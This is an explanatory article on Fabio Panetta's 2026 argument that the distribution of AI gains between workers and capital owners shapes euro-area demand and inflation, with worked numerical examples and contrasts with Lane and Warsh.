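# Fabio Panetta's case that central banks must understand who gains from AI

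## The speech and the economics needed to follow it

Fabio Panetta, governor of the Bank of Italy, is one of the officials who set interest rates for the euro area. On 21 September 2026 he said that central banks need to understand who benefits from artificial intelligence, because the distribution of the gains will help shape total spending and inflation, according to Reuters' *AI gains’ distribution will shape inflation, ECB’s Panetta says* (2026). The gains are the extra output and income that AI makes possible.

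Distribution is usually a matter for parliaments, which tax and spend. Panetta makes the narrower point that a central bank with an inflation target has a practical reason to care how new income is divided, because that affects how much households spend and when.

### What Panetta said

Panetta gave his speech, *La sfida dell'innovazione* ("The challenge of innovation", 2026), at the tenth annual research conference of the National Bank of Ukraine and Narodowy Bank Polski, the Polish central bank. The Bank of Italy lists the place as Kyiv, but he very probably spoke by video link. The organisers moved the whole event from Kyiv to online because of heavier shelling and intelligence warnings, according to *Андрій Пишний* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua that lists Panetta among the 60 speakers.

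Panetta treated AI first as a tool for central banks. It can help them extract information from large unstructured datasets and find patterns that traditional methods might miss, which should improve forecasts. He considered it more fundamental that AI is changing the economy central banks try to forecast. It will act on both demand and supply, over very different time horizons, and working out what this means for growth and inflation is "tutt'altro che semplice" (anything but simple), in the wording of Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Panetta*, an Italian agency report from the same morning.

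He then turned to credibility, meaning the public's trust that a central bank will keep inflation under control. He said central banks build it over years through solid institutions, rigorous policy and a willingness to carry out difficult reforms, and extreme circumstances then test it. This applied directly to his hosts, who were in the fifth year of a full-scale war. He added that delivering price stability and protecting independence are no longer enough, because credibility now also depends on whether central banks understand deep changes in the economy and respond to them without losing sight of their mandate.

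Panetta's claim about who benefits comes from his account of how AI changes the economy. He described two possible paths. On the automation path, AI takes over workers' tasks and income shifts to owners of capital. On the new-task path, AI creates tasks that raise demand for labour, so workers share the gains. Nordqvist (2026) noted in *Bank of Italy says the way AI gains are shared could affect* that he did not forecast which would dominate. He expected the effects to be uneven across workers, firms and sectors, with larger companies perhaps adopting AI faster than smaller ones. Differences in the pace of adoption could also alter trade, capital flows and exchange rates.

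Panetta asked fairly little of central banks. His speech called for analysis, and he proposed no new mandate and no target for how workers and owners should divide the gains. "Need to understand" is Reuters' paraphrase, not a direct quotation, but it fits the rest of the speech.

### His office and the ECB's mandate

Panetta has been governor of the Bank of Italy since November 2023. Before that he sat on the six-member Executive Board of the European Central Bank (ECB). As governor, he sits on the ECB's Governing Council, which consists of the Executive Board and the governors of the national central banks in the countries that use the euro. He is one of more than two dozen members, so his speeches do not commit the ECB to anything.

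The Governing Council decides monetary policy for the whole euro area. Its main instrument is the deposit facility rate, the interest rate commercial banks earn on money they leave overnight at the central bank. When the Council raises this rate, loans become more expensive, households and firms spend less than they otherwise would, and inflation eases after a delay. This delay is a large part of why central bankers think so much about the future.

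The ECB (2026) describes its main task, set by the European Union's treaties, as maintaining price stability in the euro area and so preserving the currency's purchasing power. The Governing Council aims for inflation of 2% over the medium term and considers inflation below that target as undesirable as inflation above it. The ECB has no target for the distribution of income, so a governor who wants it to study distribution has to show that distribution affects inflation. Panetta tries to do this.

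### Inflation in 2026

The speech came in a year of high energy prices. At a conference in Rome on 7 July, Panetta (2026) recalled in *Playing the long game* that euro-area inflation had returned to target in 2025, while the economy grew by 1.4%. War then broke out in the Persian Gulf at the end of February 2026. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which oil, gas, fertilisers and aluminium are shipped, strained supplies. Firms' costs and selling prices rose, and consumer confidence fell sharply.

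In June the Governing Council raised the deposit facility rate by a quarter of a percentage point because the inflation outlook had worsened. Staff now projected inflation of 3.0% in 2026, with a return to target only in the second half of 2027. The Council thought inflation was more likely to exceed this projection than to fall below it, partly because the strait remained closed. It also wanted to keep people's expectations of medium-term inflation steady, so that price rises would not lead to more through wages and contracts.

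Panetta defended the interest rate rise against two opposite views. Some economists hold that a central bank should ignore a temporary energy shock, but he thought this view underestimated how large and lasting the shock might be. Others saw a repeat of 2022 and wanted an equally forceful response. He answered that demand was weaker and real interest rates were higher than in 2022. He added that this shock had affected oil more than gas, and that oil shocks tend to cause smaller and less persistent inflation than gas shocks do.

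A week later, in *The economic and financial system amidst uncertainty and innovation*, Panetta (2026) told the Italian Banking Association that two opposing forces were acting on the world economy, the energy shock and the spread of AI. AI, he said, was supporting investment, trade in high-tech goods and services, and share prices, which in turn supported household wealth and consumption. These effects all add to spending, but AI may also enable the economy to produce more. Its effect on inflation depends on how much it raises spending compared with how much it raises productive capacity.

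### Demand, capacity and the output gap

Aggregate demand is total spending in an economy by households, firms, governments and foreign buyers. Productive capacity, also called potential output, is the output an economy can sustain without rising inflation. It depends on how many people work, what equipment they use and how much they produce in an hour.

The output gap is actual output minus productive capacity, which output can exceed for a while. A positive gap pushes inflation up because firms pay overtime, put off maintenance and bid workers away from one another, then raise prices to cover the extra costs. A negative gap pushes inflation down because machines and workers stand idle and firms hold prices down to win customers. Yoshimori (2026), in *When AI Confuses the Central Banker*, states the same framework in terms of growth: inflation rises when demand grows faster than productive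 capacity.

Economists often write the relation as a simple equation, a version of what they call the Phillips curve:

*inflation = expected inflation + κ × output gap + cost shocks*

Here the output gap is a percentage of capacity, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly inflation responds to it. The energy shock of 2026 enters mainly through the last term, though Panetta stressed in July that expensive energy also reduces demand by squeezing household budgets. Credibility enters through the first term. If firms and workers trust the ECB to bring inflation back to 2%, they set prices and wages with that rate in mind, and the effect of a shock fades sooner.

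In an invented example, an economy can produce €1,000 billion of output a year and spending is exactly that amount, so the output gap is zero. People expect 2% inflation, there are no cost shocks, and κ is 0.2. AI then raises productive capacity by 3%, to €1,030 billion. The effect on inflation depends on how much real spending grows over the same period.

| Growth of demand | Actual output | Output gap | Gap as % of capacity | Inflation |
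|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €1,010 billion | −€20 billion | −1.9% | 1.6% |
| 3% | €1,030 billion | zero | 0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | €1,050 billion | +€20 billion | +1.9% | 2.4% |

The same technology raises capacity by 3% in all three rows, but inflation falls in the first, stays the same in the second and rises in the third. When the economy starts in balance, higher productivity therefore lowers inflation only if demand grows more slowly than capacity.

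The first row shows disinflation, a fall in the rate of inflation. Prices still rise. A basket of goods that cost €100 a year ago now costs €101.60, when it would otherwise have cost €102. Disinflation is easily confused with deflation, which would bring the basket below €100. The "disinflationary effects of AI" that Panetta spoke of are slower price rises.

A technology that cuts costs lowers some prices, but not necessarily prices overall. If AI halves the price of a €100 translation, translations become cheaper relative to haircuts. But the customer now has €50 left over, and if she spends it, demand for haircuts and everything else goes up.

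The same holds for costs across the economy. Labour cost per unit of output is hourly pay divided by output per hour, so a 3% rise in output per hour lowers it by about 3% if pay doesn't change. But if demand keeps pace with capacity, firms still need all their workers, and competition for them raises pay until most of the saving is gone. Because pay adjusts slowly, lower costs can hold inflation down for a time even without a negative output gap, much like a fall in energy prices. If firms keep their prices unchanged during that time, the saving becomes profit, and its effect depends on what the owners do with it.

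AI can also raise inflation at first and lower it a few years later, because demand and capacity need not rise at the same time. Suppose firms in the same economy build data centres, raising spending by 1% before AI adds anything to capacity. The output gap is then +€10 billion and inflation rises to 2.2%. If capacity later reaches €1,030 billion but spending only €1,020 billion, the gap turns to −€10 billion and inflation falls to 1.8%.

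Households can cause the same sequence. In a speech on AI and monetary policy, available on the Bank for International Settlements website (BIS, 2026), ECB chief economist Philip Lane took as a benchmark a world in which people quickly understand that AI has permanently raised their future incomes and start spending more as a result. This would push inflation up early in the transition. He added that it is hardly realistic to assume people know the size and persistence of such gains in advance.

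The invented economy's capacity is known, whereas real central banks have to estimate how much their economies can produce. When output rises, they must judge whether the economy can now produce more or is producing beyond its capacity, because the two cases call for different interest rates. Panetta said in July that it is difficult to identify even one structural change in real time. It is harder still to identify several at once, when AI, ageing, climate change and geopolitical fragmentation interact.

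### Who receives income and how much of it they spend

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital as profits, interest and rent. If workers in the invented economy receive €600 billion of the original €1,000 billion, the labour share is 60%. If the whole €30 billion of AI gains then goes to owners, the labour share falls to about 58%, even though no worker has taken a pay cut. Nordqvist pointed to a similar pattern already visible in US figures, where output per hour rose while the workers' share of output hit a record low.

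The effect of extra income on demand depends partly on the marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra euro of income that a household spends. A household that receives an extra €1,000 and spends €800 of it has a marginal propensity to consume of 0.8. Economists generally find higher values among households with little money in reserve than among wealthy ones. This is one reason why the labour share can matter for aggregate demand, and hence for the output gap, even when total income is the same. Saved income can also add to demand when it finances another household's purchase of a house or a firm's purchase of new machines.

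People also save because their future income is uncertain. This precautionary saving can lower demand before anyone has lost a job or wages. In a recent example that had little to do with AI, euro area households were still saving more in 2025 than before the pandemic. Panetta's explanation was that "households consume less because they are bracing for a more uncertain future."

### The neutral interest rate

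When a gap opens between demand and capacity, a central bank can respond by changing its interest rate. To decide how much to change it, the bank would like to know the neutral interest rate, also called the natural rate or r-star. This is the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy.

A central bank's policy stance is how far its interest rate stimulates or restrains the economy, and it cannot be judged from that rate alone. Suppose the rate is 3% and people expect inflation of 2%, so the real rate is 1%. This restrains spending if the neutral rate is 0.5%, but stimulates it if the neutral rate is 1.5%.

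AI could move the neutral rate in either direction. Better prospects for productivity tend to raise it by giving firms a reason to borrow and invest. More precautionary saving, or a shift of income towards people who save a lot, tends to lower it. Nobody can observe the neutral rate directly. When Panetta charted it for the euro area in July, he showed the median of a set of estimates with wide bands around it. In September he advised central banks to give such estimates less weight than actual movements in activity, demand and inflation.

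## Panetta's argument that who gains decides when inflation falls

Panetta argues that AI affects inflation by changing who receives income. AI changes which tasks firms give to workers, and this changes wages and profits. Workers and owners of capital spend different shares of any extra income, so total spending depends on who receives it. Inflation then rises or falls depending on how that spending compares with productive capacity.

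He began with firms in the countries at the technological frontier, which were already spending heavily on computing capacity, energy, specialised labour and other scarce inputs. According to Nordqvist, Panetta said this spending could raise inflation until the supply of those inputs expanded. Later, higher productivity would normally ease the pressure on prices. How soon that happens depends partly on households, whose effect differs between the automation path and the new-task path.

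On the new-task path, workers expect to earn more, and some spend part of the money before it arrives and before AI has added much to what the economy can produce. According to Reuters' account of the speech, this could prolong inflationary pressures. On the automation path, workers are less sure of their jobs and wages, so they save more and spend less, which could bring disinflation sooner.

Inflation therefore stays high for longer on the path that is better for workers. Panetta was not recommending the path with faster disinflation, because disinflation caused by anxious households comes with weak sales and idle capacity.

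### How automation and new tasks change wages

In a series of papers including *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a model centered on the distinction between automating tasks and creating new ones. They treat production as a collection of tasks. An insurance company, for example, has to read claims, look for fraud, calculate payments and talk to upset customers. It gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

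When a machine takes over a task that people used to do, workers' share of the value of production falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. Automation also lowers costs, which lets firms expand and leaves customers with money to spend on other things. Both raise demand for workers in the tasks that machines have not taken over, which is called the productivity effect. Technology can also create tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. These tasks bring workers back into production, which is called the reinstatement effect.

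In the simplest version of the model, each task accounts for a fixed share of total costs, and the three effects fit into one line:

*total wages = share of tasks done by workers × output*

In the invented economy from the previous section, workers receive €600 billion of the €1,000 billion produced, so they do 60% of the tasks, counted by value. AI then allows output to rise by €20 billion, to €1,020 billion. If workers kept 60% of the tasks, they would receive €612 billion, and the extra €12 billion is the productivity effect.

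On the new-task path, the reinstatement effect raises workers' share of the tasks slightly, to 60.3%. Their income rises by €15 billion to €615 billion, and owners gain the other €5 billion. On the automation path, the displacement effect lowers workers' share to 58.3%. Their income falls by €5 billion to €595 billion, while owners gain €25 billion.

In this model, automation lowers total wages only if it pushes workers' share of the tasks below about 58.8%, because the displacement effect then outweighs the productivity effect. Between 58.8% and 60%, workers gain, but owners gain proportionally more.

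This also means that a mediocre technology can be worse for workers than an excellent one. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. It displaces workers as much as better technology would, but saves too little for the productivity effect to make up for the loss. So-so automation would only partly fit Panetta's account. Workers would cut their spending, as on his automation path, but the economy would gain little capacity, so most of the disinflation would come from weak demand.

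Both paths have precedents. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement and reinstatement roughly balanced in the United States in the four decades after 1947, but that displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed in the three decades after 1987. The same technology can also do both at once. A chatbot that answers customers' questions takes over the work of some call-centre staff and creates work for people who check its answers.

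### From wages to spending

Suppose, for illustration, that workers spend 80 cents of each extra euro and owners spend 20 cents. The gap is deliberately wide.

On the new-task path, workers spend €12 billion of their extra €15 billion and owners spend €1 billion of their extra €5 billion, so consumption rises by €13 billion. On the automation path, workers cut their spending by €4 billion and owners raise theirs by €5 billion, so consumption rises by only €1 billion.

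Capacity has grown by €20 billion in both cases. Someone still has to buy the remaining €7 billion of output on the new-task path, or €19 billion on the automation path. Firms might invest more, and governments or foreign customers might buy more. Otherwise the central bank can lower interest rates to encourage households and firms to spend. If none of this happens, output stays below capacity and inflation falls below target.

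The calculation covers only the first round of spending. It assumes that the full €20 billion reaches workers and owners as income, but firms earn nothing from output they cannot sell. They would cut pay, hours or dividends, and spending would fall further. A €19 billion shortfall would therefore tend to grow unless other spending filled it.

Investment could offset weak consumption. The owners on the automation path save €20 billion of their gain, but if firms borrow that money to build data centres or buy equipment, it gets spent and the shortfall largely disappears. Panetta's argument about consumption therefore also has to account for investment, because an economy with very high profits and an investment boom may have no lack of demand.

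### Before capacity grows

Panetta's claim is about timing, so the example also needs a first year, before AI has added to capacity. The economy can still produce only €1,000 billion that year, but workers already act on what they expect from AI.

If they expect the €15 billion gain, and have savings or can borrow, they spend an extra €12 billion now. If they expect the €5 billion loss, they cut spending by €4 billion. For now, owners wait until their profits arrive before changing their spending. The table shows the result for both periods, with expected inflation at 2% and κ, the response of inflation to the output gap, at 0.2, as in the earlier example. Changes in consumption are relative to the starting point.

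| | New-task path | Automation path |
|---|---|---|
| **First year: capacity €1,000 billion** | | |
| Change in consumption | +€12 billion | −€4 billion |
| Output gap | +1.2% | −0.4% |
| Inflation | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| **Later: capacity €1,020 billion** | | |
| Change in consumption | +€13 billion | +€1 billion |
| Output gap | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| Inflation | 1.9% | 1.6% |

These figures illustrate Panetta's argument. On the automation path, inflation is below 2% from the start, while on the new-task path it first rises above 2% and falls below it only when the new capacity arrives.

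In that first year, however, AI has not made anything cheaper to produce. Inflation is lower on the automation path because households have cut their spending, and output has fallen to €996 billion. If AI had already raised productivity, inflation could be the same while output was growing. A central bank that looked only at inflation might therefore mistake a fall in spending for a rise in productivity.

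Changing some of the table's assumptions could change the result. One assumption is that owners wait to receive their gains before spending them. If they also spent expected gains in advance, then on the automation path they would add €5 billion in the first year while workers cut €4 billion. Consumption would rise slightly, and there would be no early disinflation. Owners may well act first, because share prices can react within minutes to news about future profits, whereas an employee may wait a year for a pay rise. This fits Panetta's remark in July that rising share prices were supporting consumption.

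A second assumption, that workers react only to their average loss of less than 1% of pay, works in the opposite direction. In practice, most workers keep their jobs and a few lose them, and nobody knows in advance who those few will be. Suppose this uncertainty leads all workers to save an extra 1% of their €600 billion. Spending then falls by a further €6 billion, which brings the total fall to €10 billion instead of €4 billion, and inflation drops to 1.8%. Precautionary saving could therefore make the automation path more disinflationary than the lost wages alone would suggest.

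The table also leaves out the investment Panetta began with. If firms spend €10 billion on data centres in the first year, demand exceeds capacity by €22 billion on the new-task path, and inflation is 2.4%. On the automation path, the excess is €6 billion and inflation is 2.1%. Inflation rises in both cases, and who gains determines only by how much. For a country that is building a lot of AI infrastructure, the fairest reading of Panetta's argument seems to be that the distribution of gains can lengthen or shorten a period of inflationary pressure but need not decide whether there is one.

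### When distribution matters and when it does not

The example is a special case of a short formula. If an amount of income S moves from workers to owners, consumption changes by:

*change in consumption = −S × (workers' propensity to consume − owners' propensity to consume)*

Workers receive €15 billion on the new-task path and lose €5 billion on the automation path, so S is €20 billion. The propensities differ by 0.6, so consumption is €12 billion lower on the automation path, which matches the difference between the €1 billion and €13 billion above.

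The total size of the AI gains does not appear in the formula. The economy gains €20 billion of capacity on both paths, yet inflation in the later period differs by about a quarter of a percentage point. This is why Panetta thinks a central bank must follow investment, wages, profits, household confidence and consumption, as well as estimate how much output AI will add.

The difference between the two propensities matters just as much. If workers and owners spent the same fraction of extra income, moving money between them would leave consumption unchanged, and this part of the argument would fail. With a difference of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the shift of €20 billion would lower consumption by only €2 billion and inflation by about 0.04 percentage points, too little for any central bank to notice. Whether Panetta has identified a major or minor influence on inflation therefore depends on how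 households spend, which has to be measured.

The formula also treats workers and owners as separate people. Many employees own shares, often through a pension fund, and many business owners pay themselves a salary. A bank manager whose bonus shrinks while her shares rise has lost labour income and gained capital income, and her spending may hardly change. S should include only income that moves between households with different spending habits, which can be much less than the change in the labour share.

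### Uneven gains

Panetta did not predict which path would dominate, but he expected AI to affect workers, firms and sectors unevenly. These differences affect when inflation falls, even when the total gains are the same.

On the new-task path, workers' total gain of €15 billion could also be split unevenly. If well-paid specialists gained €25 billion and spent half of it, while lower-paid workers lost €10 billion and cut their spending by 90 cents for each euro lost, workers' consumption would rise by €3.5 billion, compared with €12 billion in the original example. Because the labour share is the same in both cases, a central bank that tracked only the division between wages and profits would overestimate the extra spending by €8.5 billion.

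If large companies adopt AI faster and gain an advantage that smaller rivals cannot match, they may be able to raise their markups, the difference between their prices and their costs. In a footnote to his July speech, Panetta named higher markups and greater inequality as ways AI could lower the neutral interest rate.

Rising markups would affect inflation in two opposite ways. Firms would keep the savings from AI instead of passing them on to customers, so prices would fall less or rise more. But the savings would go to owners as profit, and if owners spent little of it, weaker demand would hold prices down. Panetta's two paths include only the second effect. On an automation path with little competition, disinflation might therefore come later than he suggested.

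Sectors may also change at different speeds. A firm can stop hiring translators as soon as it trusts the software, while new occupations tend to need training, experience and customers before they employ many people. An economy could then begin on something like the automation path and end on the new-task path. Households would first save against job losses and later spend their higher wages, when more of the new capacity would exist to meet that demand. This sequence would be easier for a central bank to manage than either of Panetta's pure cases, though it would probably not be easier for displaced workers such as translators.

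### Lane's version of the argument

The ECB's Philip Lane connected distribution to demand eleven weeks before Panetta did. A colleague read Lane's speech for him in Rome on 6 July 2026, at the same research conference that Panetta addressed the next day. Lane (2026), in *AI and monetary policy*, distinguished labour-augmenting technology, which lets the same number of workers produce more, from capital-augmenting technology, which makes machines, software and other capital more productive.

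Lane said that labour-augmenting AI would raise workers' income, by an amount that depends on their bargaining power and on institutions. If AI is capital-augmenting, the extra income goes to owners and inequality grows. Greater inequality could limit how much demand grows and so dampen AI's inflationary tendencies. He cited the economist Christopher Carroll's work on why wealthier people tend to save a larger share of their income.

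The conclusion is close to Panetta's, but the two pairs of terms are not interchangeable. In the textbook model with labour and capital as the only inputs, better machines still raise wages because they give each worker more useful equipment, though owners may gain more than workers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, workers can end up worse off because a machine can take over the task itself. The €5 billion loss in the example could occur on Panetta's automation path, but textbook capital-augmenting technology would not cause it.

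If firms cannot easily replace people with machines, or machines with people, labour-augmenting technology makes equipment the scarcer input by raising workers' productivity. The owners of that equipment can then claim a larger share of income, even though each worker produces more. Lane's distinction is therefore a useful first approximation, but it is not enough to determine who gains. The task-based model comes closer to describing people's worry that AI might do their job.

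Lane also gave reasons to doubt that workers would spend expected gains early. People are used to a certain level of consumption and change it slowly. Each person is also very uncertain how AI will affect her own income, even if the average effect is positive. Lane thought it more plausible that households would learn about the effects as they happened and adjust their spending gradually, which would make the initial inflationary effect much smaller.

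If workers on the new-task path in the example spend only a quarter of the €12 billion in the first year, demand exceeds capacity by €3 billion and inflation is 2.06%, barely above target. That path would then do little to prolong inflation. On the automation path, fear might still reduce spending, since a household can put off buying a car as soon as it hears about layoffs. If Lane is right about caution, Panetta's argument is stronger for the automation path, where workers lose.

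He also gave distribution less weight than Panetta did. In his speech, he treated it as one of several factors, along with the investment needed to build and adopt AI and the extra demand for energy. Both push inflation up during the transition, and neither depends directly on how workers and owners divide the gains.

### The Bank of Italy's research

In the July footnote, Panetta cited a forthcoming paper by five economists at his own institution, the Bank of Italy, that discusses how AI and other structural forces affect the neutral rate. *The implications of AI for monetary policy*, by Esposito, Guglielminetti, Moracci and colleagues (2026), has since come out in the bank's occasional papers series.

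Its main subject is information, at least in the preliminary version that Giuseppe Ferrero of the Bank of Italy presented at a Bank of England conference in June. As Ferrero (2026) summarised the argument in *AI and Monetary Policy Strategy*, AI gives firms, households and policymakers more and faster information, and helps them use it to decide on prices, spending and investments. Shocks therefore spread through the economy more quickly.

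The work derives its results from how AI shifts supply and demand in particular markets. In the loan market, AI helps banks judge borrowers, so they are willing to lend more, and firms want to borrow more to invest. Total lending therefore rises, but the interest rate that borrowers pay could rise or fall. The work also predicts that AI will weaken some of the ways in which a central bank's decisions reach borrowers, although those decisions may take effect faster.

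AI may also affect Panetta's last step, from spending to inflation, by reducing the cost of changing prices, known as menu costs. A supermarket with electronic labels and pricing software can respond to strong demand the same day. If many firms do this, inflation responds more strongly to the output gap, which means a higher κ in the Phillips curve. In the first year of the example, raising κ from 0.2 to 0.3 would increase the difference in inflation between the two paths from 0.32 to 0.48 percentage points. AI could therefore make inflation more sensitive to who gains, even if the distribution of gains did not change.

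Ferrero also presented simulations from a separate set of notes by Andrea Fabiani and four of the paper's five authors. They used a New Keynesian model calibrated to the euro area. In such models, prices adjust slowly, households and firms look ahead, and a central bank sets the interest rate. They simulated three versions of an AI boom and compared several rules for setting that rate.

In the first simulation, productivity suddenly rises by 1% and stays there. Supply grows at once, but demand takes longer because households change their habits slowly and firms need time to adjust their investment. Inflation falls under every interest rate rule the authors tried.

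In the second simulation, productivity improves gradually over five years, as people expect, so demand can rise before supply does. Inflation stays close to target if the central bank follows the temporary rise in the neutral rate, and rises more if it does not. The third simulation gradually raises annual labour productivity growth from 1% to 1.3%. A central bank can then cause a recession and push inflation down if it moves immediately to the higher interest rate that the economy will need only in the long run.

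These results support Panetta's emphasis on timing but also suggest a rival explanation for when inflation falls. The first simulation produces early disinflation without any loss of workers' income, and the second produces early inflationary pressure without assuming that workers get most of the gains. How quickly AI raises productivity, and how much people anticipate the increase, can therefore produce both outcomes that Panetta linked to distribution.

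The simulations cannot show how much distribution would add. Ferrero presented no scenario in which income moves between workers and owners. The simulations are based on a model by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, and in its standard form all households consume the same amount and share in both wages and profits. Moving €20 billion from wages to profits would leave their consumption unchanged, as if S × 0.6 in the formula had become S × 0. To quantify Panetta's claim, economists would need a model with at least two kinds of household, one that spends most of its extra income and one that saves it.

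## The view that AI will lower inflation and allow lower interest rates

In the first Bank of Italy simulation, inflation fell because supply grew at once and demand took longer to catch up. Some officials expect AI to work in much the same way. They argue that if AI soon lets firms produce far more with the same workers, a central bank can let the economy grow quickly and keep interest rates lower than it otherwise would.

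Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) in May 2026, is the best-known holder of this view. He made the case six months earlier in *The Federal Reserve's Broken Leadership* (2025), an opinion article for the Wall Street Journal. He wrote that AI "will be a significant disinflationary force" and that higher productivity should bring large increases in workers' real pay. He blamed inflation on government spending and money creation, rather than on too much growth or workers earning too much. He also thought the Fed could make room to cut rates for households and smaller firms by shrinking its balance sheet, which it had expanded in a past crisis.

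Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has supported the idea that an AI boom can contain inflation while interest rates fall, according to Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* (2026). The idea has less support among the officials who vote on US rates.

### From output per hour to prices

The argument starts with unit labour cost, the hourly wage divided by output per hour. Suppose an insurance clerk earns $40 an hour and handles 10 claims an hour, so each claim costs $4 in labour. Her pay then rises by 4%.

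| | Productivity up 1% | Productivity up 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $41.60 | $41.60 |
| Claims per hour | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Labour cost per claim | $4.12 | $4.04 |
| Rise in unit labour cost | 3% | 1% |

Unit labour cost grows by roughly wage growth minus productivity growth. If pay rises by 4% and productivity by 1%, unit labour cost rises by about 3%, and so do prices if other costs rise at the same pace and firms keep the same markup. A central bank with a 2% target would worry about that pay rise. If productivity grew by 3% instead, the same pay rise would raise prices by only about 1%, and pay could rise by 5% without pushing inflation above target.

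Competition pushes firms to pass their savings from AI on to customers. An insurer that processes claims more cheaply can lower its premiums to win customers, and its rivals have to follow or lose business. The argument that AI will lower prices is especially strong for services such as insurance, accounting and software, where wages make up much of the cost.

One improvement of this kind lowers inflation only while it spreads. Once every insurer has the software, costs are lower but no longer falling. For a longer effect, productivity growth has to stay higher for years, which Warsh thinks is possible. In a speech in San Francisco on 16 November, he said AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*.

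Firms may also keep the saving. If productivity rises by 3% but insurers still raise prices by 3%, inflation does not fall. A labour share of 60% drops to about 58.8%, and the clerk's real pay rises by 1% instead of 3%. Warsh himself noted in *In Our Time* (2026), his August speech at the Fed's annual gathering in Jackson Hole, that profits at the large companies in the S&P 500 had grown by more than 20% in a year and that margins were "quite elevated". He did not attribute this to AI, and high profits may attract competitors who bring prices down later. But wide margins do not suggest that firms are already passing on their savings.

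Higher pay can also cancel out the saving. Warsh said in a December 2025 interview, quoted by GlobeSt (2026), that "productivity gains are the predecessor to wage gains." This delay helps his case, because unit labour cost grows slowly until pay catches up. If the clerk's pay later rises by 6% a year while her productivity grows by 3%, unit labour cost will again rise by 3%. Bigger pay rises therefore reduce what workers gain through lower inflation.

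### Mistaking growth for overheating

Even if AI raises productivity, a central bank may not notice in time. Before he took office, Warsh warned that officials who wait for official statistics to confirm the gains are "going to be late easing". He gave the example of an economy whose potential growth had risen from 2% to 3% a year. Hetzel (2026) quotes these remarks in *Reforming the Federal Reserve*.

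Suppose capacity and demand in the invented economy both grow by 3% a year. After two years, output is €1,061 billion and the true output gap is zero. A central bank that still assumes capacity grows by 2% a year estimates it at €1,040 billion. It therefore calculates that output is 2% above capacity, expects inflation of 2.4% and raises interest rates. The higher rates push demand below capacity, so people lose jobs and inflation falls below target.

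The opposite mistake is about as harmful in this example. If capacity grows by 2% but the central bank believes it is growing by 3%, it lets demand grow too fast, and inflation reaches 2.4%. Warsh acknowledged the difficulty at Jackson Hole, where he said the Fed observes only activity and can only infer what is happening to supply. His argument is therefore strongest when inflation is already low, because the central bank can then wait for better evidence at little risk.

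### Greenspan's judgement in 1996

Supporters of this view point to Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006. By September 1996 US unemployment had fallen to 5.2%, low enough that many economists expected inflation to rise. Official data showed output per hour growing by only about 1% a year, so faster pay growth seemed likely to push up prices.

Greenspan doubted the productivity data. Firms were spending heavily on computers, and their profits were rising even though pay was picking up and prices were not. This made sense only if each hour of work was producing more than the statistics showed. Fed economists who broke the figures down also found that measured productivity in many services had been falling for years, which was hard to believe because those industries were buying many computers.

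Several policymakers wanted to raise rates at the meeting of 24 September 1996. Greenspan persuaded the committee to leave its main rate, the federal funds rate, at 5.25%, and only one member voted against him. Later figures largely proved him right. Productivity growth averaged about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, then rose to between 2.5% and 3% in the second half of the 1990s. Unemployment fell to about 4% in 2000. Core consumer price inflation, which leaves out food and energy, still fell from about 2.7% in 1996 to 2.1% in 1999.

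The precedent supports patience better than it supports rate cuts, as the decisions of those years show.

| Period | Federal funds rate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 1995 to January 1996 | Cut from 6% to 5.25% | Slower growth, less inflation risk |
| September 1996 | Held at 5.25% | Greenspan's view of productivity |
| March 1997 | Raised to 5.5% | Strong demand |
| September to November 1998 | Cut to 4.75% | Financial turmoil after Russia's default |
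| June 1999 to May 2000 | Raised to 6.5% | Demand growing faster than supply |

Greenspan's insight about productivity led the Fed to skip a rate rise. The Fed's rate cuts had other reasons, and it ended the boom with rates well above their 1996 level. By then it accepted that productivity was growing fast. In a May 2000 statement quoted in Schwab's *Fed Watch*, it said demand was growing faster than "even the rapid pace of productivity-driven gains in potential supply". Schwab adds that one might fault the Fed for its last rate increases, since lower rates could have softened the 2001 recession. That is the best evidence in this episode for Warsh's worry about tight policy, though it comes from the end of the boom, not 1996.

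The starting points also differ. In 1996 the federal funds rate was about 3 percentage points above the past year's inflation, measured by the price index the Fed now targets. In September 2026, even after the Fed had raised rates, the gap was about a quarter of a point. Greenspan was also trying to explain why inflation was lower than the standard models predicted, whereas inflation has been well above target since Warsh took office. Higher energy prices and tariffs may be hiding some disinflation from AI, but nobody can infer it from the overall inflation rate as Greenspan did. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, mostly agrees with Warsh that the US economy is in a supply expansion like the one under Greenspan, but thinks the implications for monetary policy are different today.

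Faster productivity growth can even call for higher interest rates. David Doyle, an economist at the financial group Macquarie, took Warsh's remarks at his April confirmation hearing to mean that AI would raise supply more than demand. Doyle replied that in the past, higher productivity and profits led to a surge in business investment that raised the neutral rate, according to InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals ‘American Ingenuity’*. Hetzel, who studies the history of Fed policy, also sees no warrant for assuming that an AI shock should lead to lower rates. He thinks the Fed should watch for signs of strain, such as slower deliveries, shrinking inventories and rising orders, and raise rates before inflation appears.

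### How far Warsh has moved

Warsh has not always favoured lower rates. In October 2024, after inflation had fallen to 2.2%, he told CNBC that he was "puzzled" by a half-point cut, according to Employ America, an advocacy group critical of him. Thirteen months later, when the federal funds rate was already 1.4 points lower, he wanted further cuts. The group thinks his views on monetary policy depend on which party holds the White House. The timing is also consistent with a sincere change of mind about AI.

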